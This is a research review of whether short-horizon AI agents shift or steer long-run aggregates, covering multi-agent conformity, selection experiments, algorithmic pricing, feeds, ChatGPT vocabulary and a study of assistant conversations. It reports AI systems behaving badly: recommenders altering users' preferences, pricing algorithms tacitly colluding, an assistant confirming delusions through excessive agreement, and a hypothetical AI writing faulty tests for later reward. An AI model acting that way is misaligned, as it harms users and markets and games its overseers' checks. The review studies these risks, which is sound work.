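Other work complicates this scaling. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) also finds predictable outcomes above a critical size, and reports that interaction can amplify individual biases, create new ones or override existing ones. But *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested three models in groups of 20 to 500 and found that the bias tended to weaken as groups grew, while the pull of the majority stayed the same or strengthened.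 If h falls as fast as N rises, Tanaka's formula gives larger groups no advantage. According to *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found that agents agreed on arbitrary choices only below a group size that depended on the model.

Mixing different models does not necessarily make their preferences cancel out. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), which tested seven model families, populations that mixed models from the same family tended to adopt the convention the stronger model preferred.

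### Agents that work for rivals

Naming games reward agreement, but many agents in the economy serve users who want opposite things. One company's agent tries to win a customer whom another company's agent is trying to keep, and opposing legal agents argue for and against the same payment. If such agents are built on the same model and have identical habits, their effects could cancel almost perfectly, because each applies those habits in the opposite direction. Correlated errors on a benchmark would then be weak evidence of any joint effect.

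This objection is strong for the quantity the rivals compete over, but rivals often push other quantities in the same direction. If opposing legal agents both file more motions, each side's chance of winning may stay the same while the court's backlog grows. Rival advertisers can cancel each other's effect on market share and still increase total advertising. In an arms race, each country's new weapons offset its rival's in the balance of power, but the total stock of weapons grows.

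Even for the contested quantity, the pushes cancel only if the two sides are closely balanced. Suppose each of a million agents pushes by 1, with 505,000 pushing up and 495,000 pushing down. The average push is 0.01, which at r = 0.002 eventually displaces the aggregate by 5. If each user instead chooses a side by tossing a coin and then keeps to it, the typical imbalance is 1,000 agents. The average push is then 0.001 and the eventual displacement is 0.5, about 30 times what it would be if users chose again independently at every step. Equal numbers are also not enough if one side can afford better agents. But a losing side may respond by using more agents, which acts as a restoring force.

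### Similar outputs with different effects

The hiring simulations of Kim and colleagues show that the measured effect of many agents can depend heavily on the choice of aggregate. In one simulation, each firm interviews its top quarter of applicants, so the total number of interviews is fixed. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead uses a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent get none, because the models tend to reject the same people. Some of the applicants without interviews may be poor fits for the job.

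In another simulation, 30 firms with one vacancy each choose among 60 applicants. Correlated rankings cannot change total employment much, because the number of vacancies fixes it, but they do change who gets the jobs and at which firms. When all firms use the same model, hired applicants end up at firms they like better, because those it ranks highly receive several offers and can choose. The firms do worse at hiring the best applicants than when each uses one of the latest models. Correlated rankings could still shift other aggregates, such as the share of jobs held by people with a certain kind of résumé.

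Conversely, outputs that look different can have the same effect. A thousand support agents might each word an apology differently but all promise that someone will call back. The messages could score as diverse on a measure of textual similarity, even though each adds a call to the backlog.

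## The difference between shifting an aggregate and steering it

The four premises establish only that the agents shift the aggregate. The stronger conclusion, that limits on horizon fail to confine AI consequentialism, also requires steering. The difference matters most when somebody tries to stop the effect. Suppose the occupants of the insulated building are overheating it because they like warm desks, and an engineer gives each of them a heated chair that uses a tenth of the power. They switch off their heaters, and the building warms a tenth as fast. A landlord who had handed out the heaters to make the building hot would notice the change and find another way to heat it.

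The two situations can look the same until someone intervenes, because the temperature rises steadily in both. The literature on agency and goals offers three tests for telling them apart.

### Three tests

The *disturbance test* is whether a system returns to an outcome after being pushed away from it. The test comes from *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020), which defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting points to a small set of target states, and keeps doing so when disturbed. A ball rolling in a valley meets this definition. So does a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess, since it still reaches 1.414 if someone overwrites the guess halfway through. A billiard table does not qualify, because moving one ball changes where the balls come to rest. Neither does a satellite, because it stays in its new orbit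 after a nudge.

Flint's definition leaves out intentions and does not require a separate optimizing part. A growing tree qualifies, although no identifiable part of it optimizes the rest. This makes the test easy to apply to a population, but also too easy to pass. In the two-room building, a small, constantly running heater keeps the temperature gap between the rooms wider than it would otherwise be. If a technician removes the extra gap once, it slowly comes back. The heater and the building together therefore pass the test, even if the person with the heater has never thought about the other room. The building's average temperature fails because its restoring rate is zero. With a constant push, the result depends on the restoring rate and is no evidence of anyone's aims. Failing the test is more informative, since a process that was steering an aggregate would normally act to correct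 a disturbance.

The *adaptation test* is whether the process would act differently if its effect on the outcome were different. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents in roughly this way, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that blocks a pipe reduces the flow of water, but it fails the test because it would not do anything different if the pipe were wider.

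Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go three times in four. If it heads right, it gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If the ice changes so that the mouse slips the wrong way three times in four, heading right succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, and a mouse that has had the chance to learn this will head left.

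Kenton and colleagues also separate what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. The mouse wants to be in a certain position only as a means to the cheese, so it would stop adapting to the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese.

Whether a thermostat passes the test depends on whether its design process is included. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat alone fails. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process pass together. Kenton and colleagues treat trained AI systems similarly. A policy that no longer learns after training generally fails the test, while the training process that produced it passes.

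Under the *explanation test*, which uses Barak and Edelman's definition, an agent has a goal if trying to achieve it is "the most parsimonious explanation" of the agent's past actions, allowing for its other aims and constraints. They make this judgment in hindsight. For example, chess experts often cannot see the point of a move when AlphaZero makes it, but understand by the end of the game what the program was pursuing.

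Barak and Edelman had individual agents in mind, but one can try the same comparison on a population. "The occupants are trying to heat the building" and "each occupant wants a warm desk" both explain a rising temperature. Only the second explains why people turn off their heaters when they leave their desks for lunch.

This test shares a weakness that Kenton and colleagues identify in a related definition, which counts a system as an agent if an objective allows a shorter description of its behaviour. That definition depends only on what the system actually did, so it may count the rock as an agent. It also fails when a system has only two possible behaviours, because no objective could shorten the description. Similarly, two explanations of a population may fit its past equally well and differ only in what they predict for new circumstances. The adaptation test distinguishes them, but it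 is much harder to carry out on an economy than in a computer simulation.

Even if no agent in a population pursues a long-run outcome, the population as a whole might, so testing its members one at a time is not enough. Kenton and colleagues show this with the *actor-critic* design, which developers use to train AI systems with rewards. Training adjusts one component, the actor, to choose whatever action the other component, the critic, rates highest. It adjusts the critic so that its ratings match the rewards that follow. Neither component has high reward as its own objective. In a diagram that treats only the critic as an agent, the system appears to have no incentive to influence its surroundings or its reward, which Kenton and colleagues say is wrong. The incentive appears when one treats the pair as a single agent.

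### Outcomes that nobody chose

A footpath across a lawn passes only the disturbance test. Each walker takes the straight line between two doors because it is quickest, and after a few months the grass along that line is dead. If a gardener reseeds it, the walkers soon wear it away again. But they would take the same line even if their shoes made the grass grow thicker, so they are not steering the state of the lawn. Wanting to reach the other door also explains their behaviour better than wanting a path, because they all walk round when the line is flooded.

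In *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966), which is about the limits of markets, the economist Alfred Kahn described a case with a worse outcome, retold in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016). In the 1950s, a passenger railway was the only all-weather way to reach Ithaca, New York. It was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. The railway earned too little to continue and closed the line in May 1959, which dismayed the people who had been avoiding it.

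Kahn argued that if a hundred consumers each choose x, and the market responds with a large change X, it does not follow that they would have voted for X. He proposed that travellers ask themselves how much they would have pledged each year to keep the trains. Judging by his own answer, they would have pledged more than they spent on tickets.

The travellers did not steer the line towards closure. A traveller who knew that the railway was safe for fifty years would have taken the bus on the same sunny days, since no single trip could save the line or close it. Their dismay at the closure also makes it unlikely that they were trying to get rid of the trains. The railway company, however, had a long horizon. It was looking after its finances and would have kept the line open if the same trips had brought in more money. The Ithaca case is therefore not a pure example of short-horizon agents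 changing the long run, because a company with a long horizon closed the line in response to the travellers' choices.

### Drivers who act as if they shared an objective

The walkers and the travellers do not behave as if they were jointly pursuing the outcome they cause, but some populations do, even though none of their members has that objective. The clearest examples occur in *potential games*, which the game theorists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley studied. In a game, each player's cost depends on everyone's choices. A potential game also has a single function of those choices, called the *potential*, which changes by exactly as much as a player's own cost whenever that player alone switches.

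A player who switches to save something therefore lowers the potential by the amount saved. If there are finitely many players and options, the potential has finitely many possible values, so players who switch one at a time, and only when they gain by it, must eventually stop. No player can then do better by switching alone, which game theorists call a *Nash equilibrium*. The players have reached a low point of the potential without needing to know that it exists.

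In an example by the economist Arthur Pigou, drivers choose between two roads. The first always takes an hour. The second takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it. Suppose 60 out of 100 drivers are on the second road and one more driver switches to it from the first. That driver's journey falls from 1 hour to 0.61, a saving of 0.39. The other 60 drivers each lose 0.01 hours, or 0.6 in total, so the drivers together spend 0.21 hours more on the road.

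The potential has to fall by 0.39 here. To construct it, imagine the drivers joining the second road one after another, and add up the journey time each would face on joining: 0.01, then 0.02, and so on. Then add 1 for each driver still on the first road. With a very large number of drivers, this sum per driver is

x²/2 + 1 − x

The average journey time is different. A share x of the drivers takes x hours and the rest take 1 hour, which gives

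x² + 1 − x

| Share on the second road | Potential | Average journey, in hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The potential, x²/2 + 1 − x, falls all the way to x = 1, because the second road is faster until everybody is on it. The average journey is shortest at x = 1/2, when drivers split evenly between the roads and take 45 minutes on average. Drivers who each choose the faster road all end up with a one-hour journey, a third longer than that average. They behave as if they were jointly minimising the potential, though none of them is trying to and the result is worse for the group.

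This population does well on the tests. Suppose roadworks force half the drivers onto the first road for a while. If a tenth of those on the first road switch back each day after the works end, more than 99 per cent of drivers are on the second road again after 38 days. The drivers also adapt. If new traffic lights add half an hour to the second road, the population settles at x = 1/2, the lowest point of the new potential. The explanation "they minimise the potential" predicts the traffic on both roads, but "each driver wants a quick journey" predicts it equally well and is also true of the individual drivers.

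But the drivers' joint objective extends no further into the future than their individual objectives. Suppose the second road crosses an old bridge that every crossing weakens slightly. The potential has no term for the bridge's condition, so exactly as many drivers would use it if crossings strengthened it instead. The population therefore steers its journey times but only shifts the condition of the bridge. Once the damage requires a speed limit, the second road becomes slower and drivers start to avoid it, but only after the wear has happened.

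The same holds for potential games in general. The potential changes only when some player's cost changes, so a consequence that enters nobody's cost cannot affect it. Adding more short-horizon players therefore does not give the population a long-run objective, which is a serious problem for any argument that aggregation alone can turn shifting into steering.

Many games have no potential. Suppose two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. The loser can always gain by switching, so the improving switches cycle forever. A potential would have to fall at every switch and still return to its starting value after a full cycle, which is impossible. A population of rivals may therefore not act as if it had any joint objective, even a short-term one.

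Someone outside the game can change what the population minimises. Suppose a road authority charges each driver on the second road a toll worth x hours, which is the delay that driver causes to the others. Travel time and toll on the second road now add up to 2x hours, so the drivers split evenly, and the potential becomes x² + 1 − x, the same as the average journey time. If the authority also raised the toll whenever inspectors found the bridge weaker, the authority and the drivers together would be steering the condition of the bridge, even though the drivers would still be thinking only about today's journey.

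### Selecting agents by their long-run results

A long-run result can also influence behaviour by changing which agents there are. Suppose a company runs a customer-support agent in each of 100 branches, and the agents have slightly different habits. Every year, the company replaces the agents in the branches with the fewest subscription renewals with copies of the agents from the branches with the most. Any habit that increases renewals will tend to spread, whether it does so by, for example, solving problems properly or making cancellation confusing. If each round doubles the odds that a branch has the habit, a habit that starts in one branch will be in more than half of them after seven years.

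Each agent still plans only to the end of the conversation. But if confusing customers had reduced renewals, the company's selection would have removed the habit instead of spreading it. The company and its agents together pass the adaptation test for yearly renewals, even if nobody at the company knows what the habit is.

Barak and Edelman argue that training for a short-term objective will reliably produce a long-term goal only if the two are correlated or causally related. They imagine an AI that develops software and also writes the tests for its own future work. It could write one faulty test, accept a low reward for it, and then earn high rewards on later tasks. They expect it not to, because training maximises the reward for each task separately. However, if a company also chose among such systems by their total reward over a year, it would create a connection between the short-term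 objective and a long-term goal.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested a situation much like this one. Their learner repeatedly played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
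| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward in the present step by half a point but lowers it in the next by a full point. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained their learners to count only the present reward, so the intended behaviour was to defect, and the ordinary learners almost always did. This result supports Barak and Edelman's expectation.

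The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners at once. After every interval of T steps, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the speed of learning. Each learner still counted only the present reward, but in large populations the learners now often cooperated. Cooperation was more common with shorter intervals and larger populations. Krueger and colleagues expected population size to have this effect because a large population is more likely to include an exceptionally cooperative learner, which the selection step then copies.

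A prediction task gave a similar result. The learner had to predict two random numbers with a mean of zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable in the next step, and so easier to predict. Under ordinary training, learners did not exploit this. With selection, they often made a worse prediction in one step to make later ones easier.

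In their most realistic experiment, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender whose choices changed both what users liked and which users stayed. These changes also happened under ordinary training, because the researchers had built them into the simulation. Selection among 20 recommenders improved accuracy and made both changes faster. At equal accuracy, selection produced larger changes than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60 per cent and smaller ones when it was below, which suggests that only fairly capable recommenders benefited from changing their users.

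As a remedy, the researchers tried *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. The next learner in that copy then benefits from the earlier learner's cooperation, so cooperating no longer improves a learner's own rank. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the ordinary level in most settings, though cooperation remained as high as 20 per cent with ten learners and T = 1. The method did not work well in the recommender simulation.

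These systems were very small. In the cooperation game, a learner's entire policy was a single number, and the recommender was a one-layer network. The experiments show that selection can make short-horizon learners act for later rewards, but they don't estimate how often this happens when companies choose among today's models.

Kenton and colleagues later identified a less obvious way for long-run effects to influence a system. An earlier proposal was to train a recommender on clicks predicted from a model of users' original opinions, instead of on real clicks. This was supposed to remove any incentive to change those opinions. But developers usually build such a model from records of past clicks, which earlier recommendations had already influenced. If people started to react differently to recommendations, the records would change, which would change the predictions and then the recommendations.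 A recommender trained this way therefore passes the adaptation test for its influence on people's opinions. Whether the proposal works depends on where developers get the user model, which the original diagram of the system did not specify.

### Where the long horizon is

A defender of short-horizon AI can reply that in these cases the selecting process has the long horizon, not the agents. Kenton and colleagues' treatment of the thermostat supports this reply, since the support agents are like the thermostat and the company that compares yearly renewals is like its designers. The confinement claim is about short-horizon AI systems, so a far-sighted company that uses them is not a counterexample.

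The reply is correct about who is steering, and it is useful in practice because it draws attention to the period over which companies judge their models. A company that trains models myopically and then keeps the ones with the best yearly sales is still selecting for outcomes over a year.

The reply is weaker as reassurance, though, because a process can select agents without anyone planning ahead. Population-based training copies the learners that did best, without predicting anything. A market can have the same effect when companies whose agents do badly over a year lose their customers and close. A manager could decide to judge a company's models by the week instead of the year, but no one can make that decision for a market.

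Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation where no process had a longer horizon. Population-based training produced some even when it selected after every step. Their explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step ago, so its present reward is already higher. To check this, they ran Q-learning, a standard method in which a learner keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, without any selection. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It had mostly cooperated just after cooperating, when the reward was 0, and defected just after defecting, when the reward was −0.5, so cooperating seemed about as good as defecting. Defecting would have looked better if cooperating had not raised the reward one step later, so this learner was responding to an effect beyond its outcome period. But the effect was only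 one step beyond it, far short of a plan that takes years.

Selection needs repeated rounds, so a company that compares yearly results can steer what happens within a year or so, but not an outcome that takes fifty years or happens only once. It also needs differences between agents. In the two-room building, a heater at first warms mostly its own room, so someone who compares the rooms early can tell whose habits made the difference. They can no longer tell once the heat has spread evenly.

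Weak links between blocks make selection easier because they keep an agent's long-run effects close to the agent for long enough to count for or against it. When all the agents share an aggregate equally, as occupants share a building's average temperature, selection among them can't act on it because it is the same for every occupant. Steering the temperature would take someone who compares whole buildings, or a landlord who monitors the thermometer.

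## Measured cases in pricing, recommendation and language

The examples of heaters, roads and naming games illustrate the aggregation argument, but they cannot show whether short-horizon systems shift anything outside a model or a laboratory. Researchers have now measured the effects of algorithms on prices, political attitudes, everyday speech and users' beliefs. Pricing has the cleanest evidence on horizons, because researchers can set each seller's horizon exactly in a simulated market.

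### Pricing algorithms that value future profit

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two pricing algorithms compete in a simulated market. Both used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that also produced cooperation in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Each algorithm chose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous period's prices. It weighted each period's profit at 95 per cent of the period before, so all future periods together counted 19 times as much as the present one.

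The aggregate here is the market's price level. At the competitive price, neither seller can gain by changing its own price alone, while the monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit. Nobody told the algorithms to cooperate and they could not communicate, yet their profits ended up 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, depending on the settings for learning and experimentation. In a typical setting they took about 850,000 periods to settle, or 24 years if each period lasted 15 minutes, although prices started to rise much earlier.

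Calvano and colleagues then forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other algorithm responded by cutting its own, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases once these later periods were counted. When the forced cut was small, both algorithms priced even lower in the next period before recovering. This further drop makes sense as a punishment for undercutting, and would be unlikely in a system that mechanically drifts back to a resting point.

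The algorithms also learned different prices when the consequences of a price cut changed. Algorithms without memory cannot punish a rival's cut, and they learned to price almost competitively. This result meets the adaptation test, so the learners steered the price in this case.

But the sellers valued future profit, so the result does not show what short-horizon agents can do. The study even gives the confinement claim some support. When Calvano and colleagues reduced the weight on the next period's profit from 95 to 35 per cent, the sellers' gain fell from over 80 per cent of the possible extra profit to 16 per cent. Much of the remaining gain could come from the coarse list of prices. The gain rose slightly when they reduced the weight further, which they attribute to a side effect on the speed of learning.

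### Pricing algorithms that ignore future profit

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, tested sellers whose only goal was profit in the current period and which had no memory of past prices. Two sellers each paid 2 to supply a product and could charge up to 10. The cheaper seller got all the customers, and they split the customers evenly if their prices were equal. Under competition, the price should be about 2.03 or 2.13, just above cost.

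Each seller kept an estimate of the profit from each of 100 possible prices and always charged the price with the highest estimate. The three versions differed only in how sellers updated their estimates. In the first, a seller updated only the estimate for the price it had just charged. In the second, it also worked out what every other price would have earned and updated all 100 estimates. In the third, it updated as in the first, but also corrected any estimates that contradicted the rule that a higher price cannot attract more customers.

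| What a seller updates | Median final price | Range over 100 runs | Periods until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the price it charged | 8.34 | 5.06 to 10 | Up to 4,600 |
| Every price | 2.13 | 2.13 in every run | About 105 |
| The price it charged, plus estimates that had to be wrong | 2.13 | 2.03 to 3.84 | Under 500 |

The high prices in the first version come from out-of-date estimates. All the estimates start too high, so each price a seller tries earns less than expected, and the seller lowers its estimate for that price and tries another. Eventually both sellers happen to charge the same high price when half the market earns each of them more than it expects from any other price, so neither has a reason to change.

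At a price of 8.34, each seller earns about 3.17 per period. Undercutting by one step would earn a seller about 6.24, because it would win the whole market. But the seller's estimate for that lower price is 3.17 or less, partly because it dates from when the rival charged a different price. The seller never tries the lower price again, so it never corrects the estimate.

Asker and colleagues did not test whether the final prices would survive a disturbance, but their updating rule suggests that the high price is fragile. Suppose a seller estimates that the lower price earns 3.0, and someone forces it to charge that price once. Each new result makes up a tenth of the updated estimate, so the estimate rises to 3.32. This is above the 3.17 for the high price, so the seller keeps undercutting. The high price would then collapse, whereas the algorithms of Calvano and colleagues restored theirs.

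These sellers shifted the price without steering it. All three versions had the same one-period objective, so the objective cannot explain why only one ended far above the competitive price. The shift took up to thousands of periods, while the sellers considered only a single period, so this is the most direct evidence that short-horizon agents can move an aggregate far beyond their horizon.

Calvano and colleagues raise a good objection to results of this kind, which is that a company would soon replace an algorithm that misses such an easy profit. That is likely if the company tests lower prices. But a company that only looks at its accounts sees a profit of 3.17 per period, compared with about 0.06 at the competitive price of 2.13, and has little reason to replace the algorithm. Calvano and colleagues' own short-sighted learners set near-competitive prices, which shows that the design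 also matters a great deal.

### Sellers that ignore their rivals

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, studied two sellers whose algorithms continually experimented with prices, each as if it were alone in the market. Each algorithm favoured prices that had earned well so far, with a bonus for prices it had rarely tried. The competitive price was 0.40 and the monopoly price was 0.80.

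When there was a lot of random noise in the profits, the final prices were close to 0.40. With very little noise, they were close to 0.80, because the two algorithms received nearly the same results and therefore tried the same prices at the same time.

The demand formula of Hansen and colleagues shows why it matters whether sellers experiment at the same time. If both sellers charge 0.80, each earns 0.192 per period. A seller that tried 0.53 alone would earn 0.256 and learn that a lower price raises profit. But if both try 0.53 together, each earns only 0.170, and both learn that a lower price reduces profit. With an algorithm that tried prices at random 1 per cent of the time, the experiments no longer coincided and prices stayed competitive at every noise level.

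This is a clear case of a common bias among agents that do not communicate. Both sellers overestimate how much their own price cuts hurt them. The case is weaker evidence about horizons, because these algorithms aim for the best total profit over two million periods, so their outcome period is long. The price is still shifted rather than steered, since neither algorithm has a model of its rival or represents how its own experiments affect the other.

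Hansen and colleagues also looked at 830 products on Amazon. Where demand seemed steadiest, the top two sellers charged more relative to other sellers, as the simulations would predict. Their prices also tended to move more closely together, but that difference was not statistically significant. The researchers did not know which algorithms the sellers used or what the products cost to supply, so they do not claim that their mechanism explains the pattern.

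### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides field evidence from petrol stations in Germany. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but the companies do not disclose what it optimises or over what period. The aggregate outcome is the stations' profit margin on fuel.

No list of adopters existed, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes happened around the time the software became available. Stations that adopted it may have differed from those that didn't, for example because they expected higher margins anyway, so the researchers used adoption by a station's headquarters to predict adoption by the station itself.

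In their 2021 working paper, Assad and colleagues found that margins increased after adoption only at stations with competitors, whereas better demand forecasting alone should also have helped stations with no competitor nearby. The 2020 working paper by Assad, Clark and colleagues found that in markets with exactly two stations, margins did not change when one station adopted the software but rose by 28 per cent when both did. That figure is from an early version of the study, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact size.

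Margins also rose only after a delay. This fits the idea that the algorithms gradually learned to avoid price competition, since better forecasting should have raised margins quickly. If they did learn this, they learned it much faster than the simulated sellers of Calvano and colleagues, which would have needed decades at one price change every 15 minutes. The delay could also have other causes, such as managers slowly coming to trust the software and giving it more control.

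The study covers stations that started using the software, so it does not show whether margins would fall if they stopped. It also does not show whether anyone steered the outcome. In a 2023 article about the findings, two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, conclude only that the software may have softened competition. The same pattern could come from far-sighted algorithms that punish price cuts, short-sighted ones with out-of-date estimates, or a supplier that designs its product to keep margins high. Only the second explanation would support the aggregation argument. To tell them apart, someone would have to inspect the software, or force a price cut at one station and see how its competitor responds.

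### Social media feeds

A recommendation system selects which posts a user sees, often by predicting which ones they will click on or share. These reactions come within seconds or minutes, while a country's political attitudes change over years. If short-horizon agents shift any slow-changing aggregate, political attitudes seem a likely example.

Experiments have given mixed results. Around the 2020 US election, researchers changed the feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users for weeks and found little change in their political attitudes. In a 2025 experiment on X, researchers re-ranked posts by how much hostility towards political opponents they contained, which changed how users felt about the other party.

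The two results are compatible. The X experiment targeted one kind of content, which there was good reason to expect would affect those feelings. It shows that a feed can change an attitude, but not that ordinary ranking does so as much. The Facebook and Instagram experiments come closer to testing ordinary ranking, and they are evidence against a large, fast effect. None of these experiments ran long enough to test for a slow effect.

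Suppose a feed pushes an attitude steadily in one direction and would eventually move it by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and that half of any displacement fades in five years. After 12 weeks, the attitude has moved by only 0.31 points. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, an experiment that simply compares two groups of 10,000 has a standard error of 0.28 points, so it would probably find no significant change. A good chance of detecting the effect would require about 63,000 people in each group. A null result therefore doesn't rule out a slow shift that eventually becomes large.

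A positive result is just as ambiguous about the long run. Suppose a two-week experiment moves an attitude by 1 point:

| Time for half of a displacement to fade | Eventual change if the push continues | Change left two weeks after the push stops |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.3 points | 0.25 points |
| One year | 38 points | 0.97 points |

The measurement at the end of the experiment is the same in both rows. A second survey two weeks later could tell them apart if the experiment is large enough to measure such small changes. For the aggregation argument, a follow-up after the feed returns to normal can therefore be more useful than a somewhat longer experiment. But the 38 points depend on the push staying constant and on resistance not growing as the attitude moves, which is unlikely for such a large change.

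Comparing two groups of users has another limit that a longer experiment does not remove. Suppose ranking rewards angry posts, and politicians write angrier speeches as a result. People in both groups hear those speeches, so the difference between the groups does not include the speeches' effect. Measuring it would require using different rankings for whole regions or countries, or making a comparison over time, which is harder to interpret.

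For the same reasons, it is still unclear whether feeds shift political attitudes over years. These experiments also do not test for steering, because the researchers chose the changes themselves. Given what Krueger and colleagues found about selection among recommenders, it would help to know over what period a platform compares its ranking systems.

### Words that spread from ChatGPT into speech

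The record for vocabulary is longer. Early versions of ChatGPT used certain words, above all "delve", far more than people did. They produced these words one reply at a time and did not have to take into account what people would say next year. The preference was nearly the same in every conversation, and a single model, GPT-3.5, dominated the market for about 18 months, so millions of separate conversations had the same bias.

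*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such words entered human speech. The latest version of the study, from 2026, uses 824,634 podcast episodes. The researchers kept only episodes that sounded unscripted, because a script might contain text from ChatGPT. They compared each word's use with that of other words that ChatGPT does not favour and whose use had followed a similar path before its release in November 2022. They estimated ChatGPT's effect from the gap that opened after the release.

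In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in about 44 per cent more episodes than expected between 13 and 18 months after the release. The rise was about 30 per cent in education and business podcasts, though the evidence for education was weaker. A general sample showed a weak rise of 9 per cent, and sports podcasts showed a slight fall.

Other words rose along with "delve". Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly, and eight became less common, two of them clearly. When the researchers repeated the analysis using earlier dates instead of ChatGPT's release date, these words showed no comparable rise. This makes it less likely that the model merely copied an existing trend.

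An experiment with 496 people supports the explanation that people pick up words from chatbots. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After a three-minute distraction, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the other word 23 per cent of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The effect outlasted the conversation, but the experiment did not test whether it lasts for months.

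The use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell. In the last six months of the data, which end in April 2026, it was 15 per cent below the expected level in science and technology podcasts and 35 per cent below it in the general sample. An ordinary restoring force brings a displaced aggregate back towards its old level but not past it, so something else must have pushed usage down.

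Yakura and colleagues suggest two such pushes. People began to avoid the word once it was known as a sign of AI writing, and later OpenAI models used it less than people do. But "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than expected. Speakers may have corrected only the change they had heard about. If so, the strong correction of one well-known effect is poor evidence that less noticeable effects will also fade.

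ChatGPT shifted these words without steering them, since it would have written "delve" just as often if no listener had ever repeated it. OpenAI may have steered in the later period, if it changed its models because of the word's reputation. The study covers only English, and people who appear on podcasts are not typical speakers. A small change in vocabulary also does little harm in itself. The study is useful for the aggregation argument because researchers could follow the rise and, in some cases, the fall of an aggregate over more than three years.

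### Conversations that may distort users' beliefs

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for more serious effects in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, so that no person had to read users' messages. On a test set, the main classifier came within one severity level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time.

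Developers often train assistants partly on which responses people prefer. Sharma and colleagues note that most such data records short-term preferences, which may differ from users' long-term interests. The paper mainly concerns *disempowerment potential*, a conversation's potential to lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not their own, or take actions they would not endorse. In a severe case of false belief, the assistant might confirm a user's delusion that the government is plotting against them.

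About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The risk to someone asking a single question is small, and it is smaller still for technical work. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 severe cases a day. They also found signs in 0.048 per cent of conversations that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief, which would be 48,000 a day. The 100 million is an assumption, and other assistants may have higher or lower rates. Some users will also have many of these conversations, so the number of people affected would be lower.

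A large total does not necessarily mean that an aggregate has moved. One user may become convinced that a colleague is stalking them and another that they are a prophet, but these errors do not add up to a shift in any one public belief. They could still add up to a change in another aggregate, such as how often people check what a chatbot tells them. The most common mechanism was excessive agreement with what the user already believed, a bias that many conversations can share even when the beliefs are unrelated.

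To study changes over time, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, particularly from about June 2025. A shift towards more personal subjects cannot fully explain the rise, since the rate also increased within the riskiest subjects. The researchers do not attribute it to a single cause, and the kind of user who leaves a rating may have changed, or users may have become more willing to talk about their problems. Signs of actual harm also rose in mid-2025 but fell again towards the end of the period.

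Because the study examines each conversation separately, it cannot show whether users later corrected their beliefs. Some users expressed regret after sending messages Claude had written for them, but most of those who adopted false beliefs did not, which suggests that users may be slower to correct this kind of error.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Training on such ratings alone could make these conversations more common. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a model of the kind Anthropic uses to score responses during training would favor disempowering responses. They generated 32 responses to each of 360 artificial prompts and had the model choose among them. Its choices were neither much more nor much less likely to be disempowering than the average response.

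These results give no evidence that a process steers users towards dependence or false beliefs. A training process that responds to immediate approval would work the same way whether users' judgment improved or got worse over the following years. Testing whether it changes their judgment would require following the same people for a long time.

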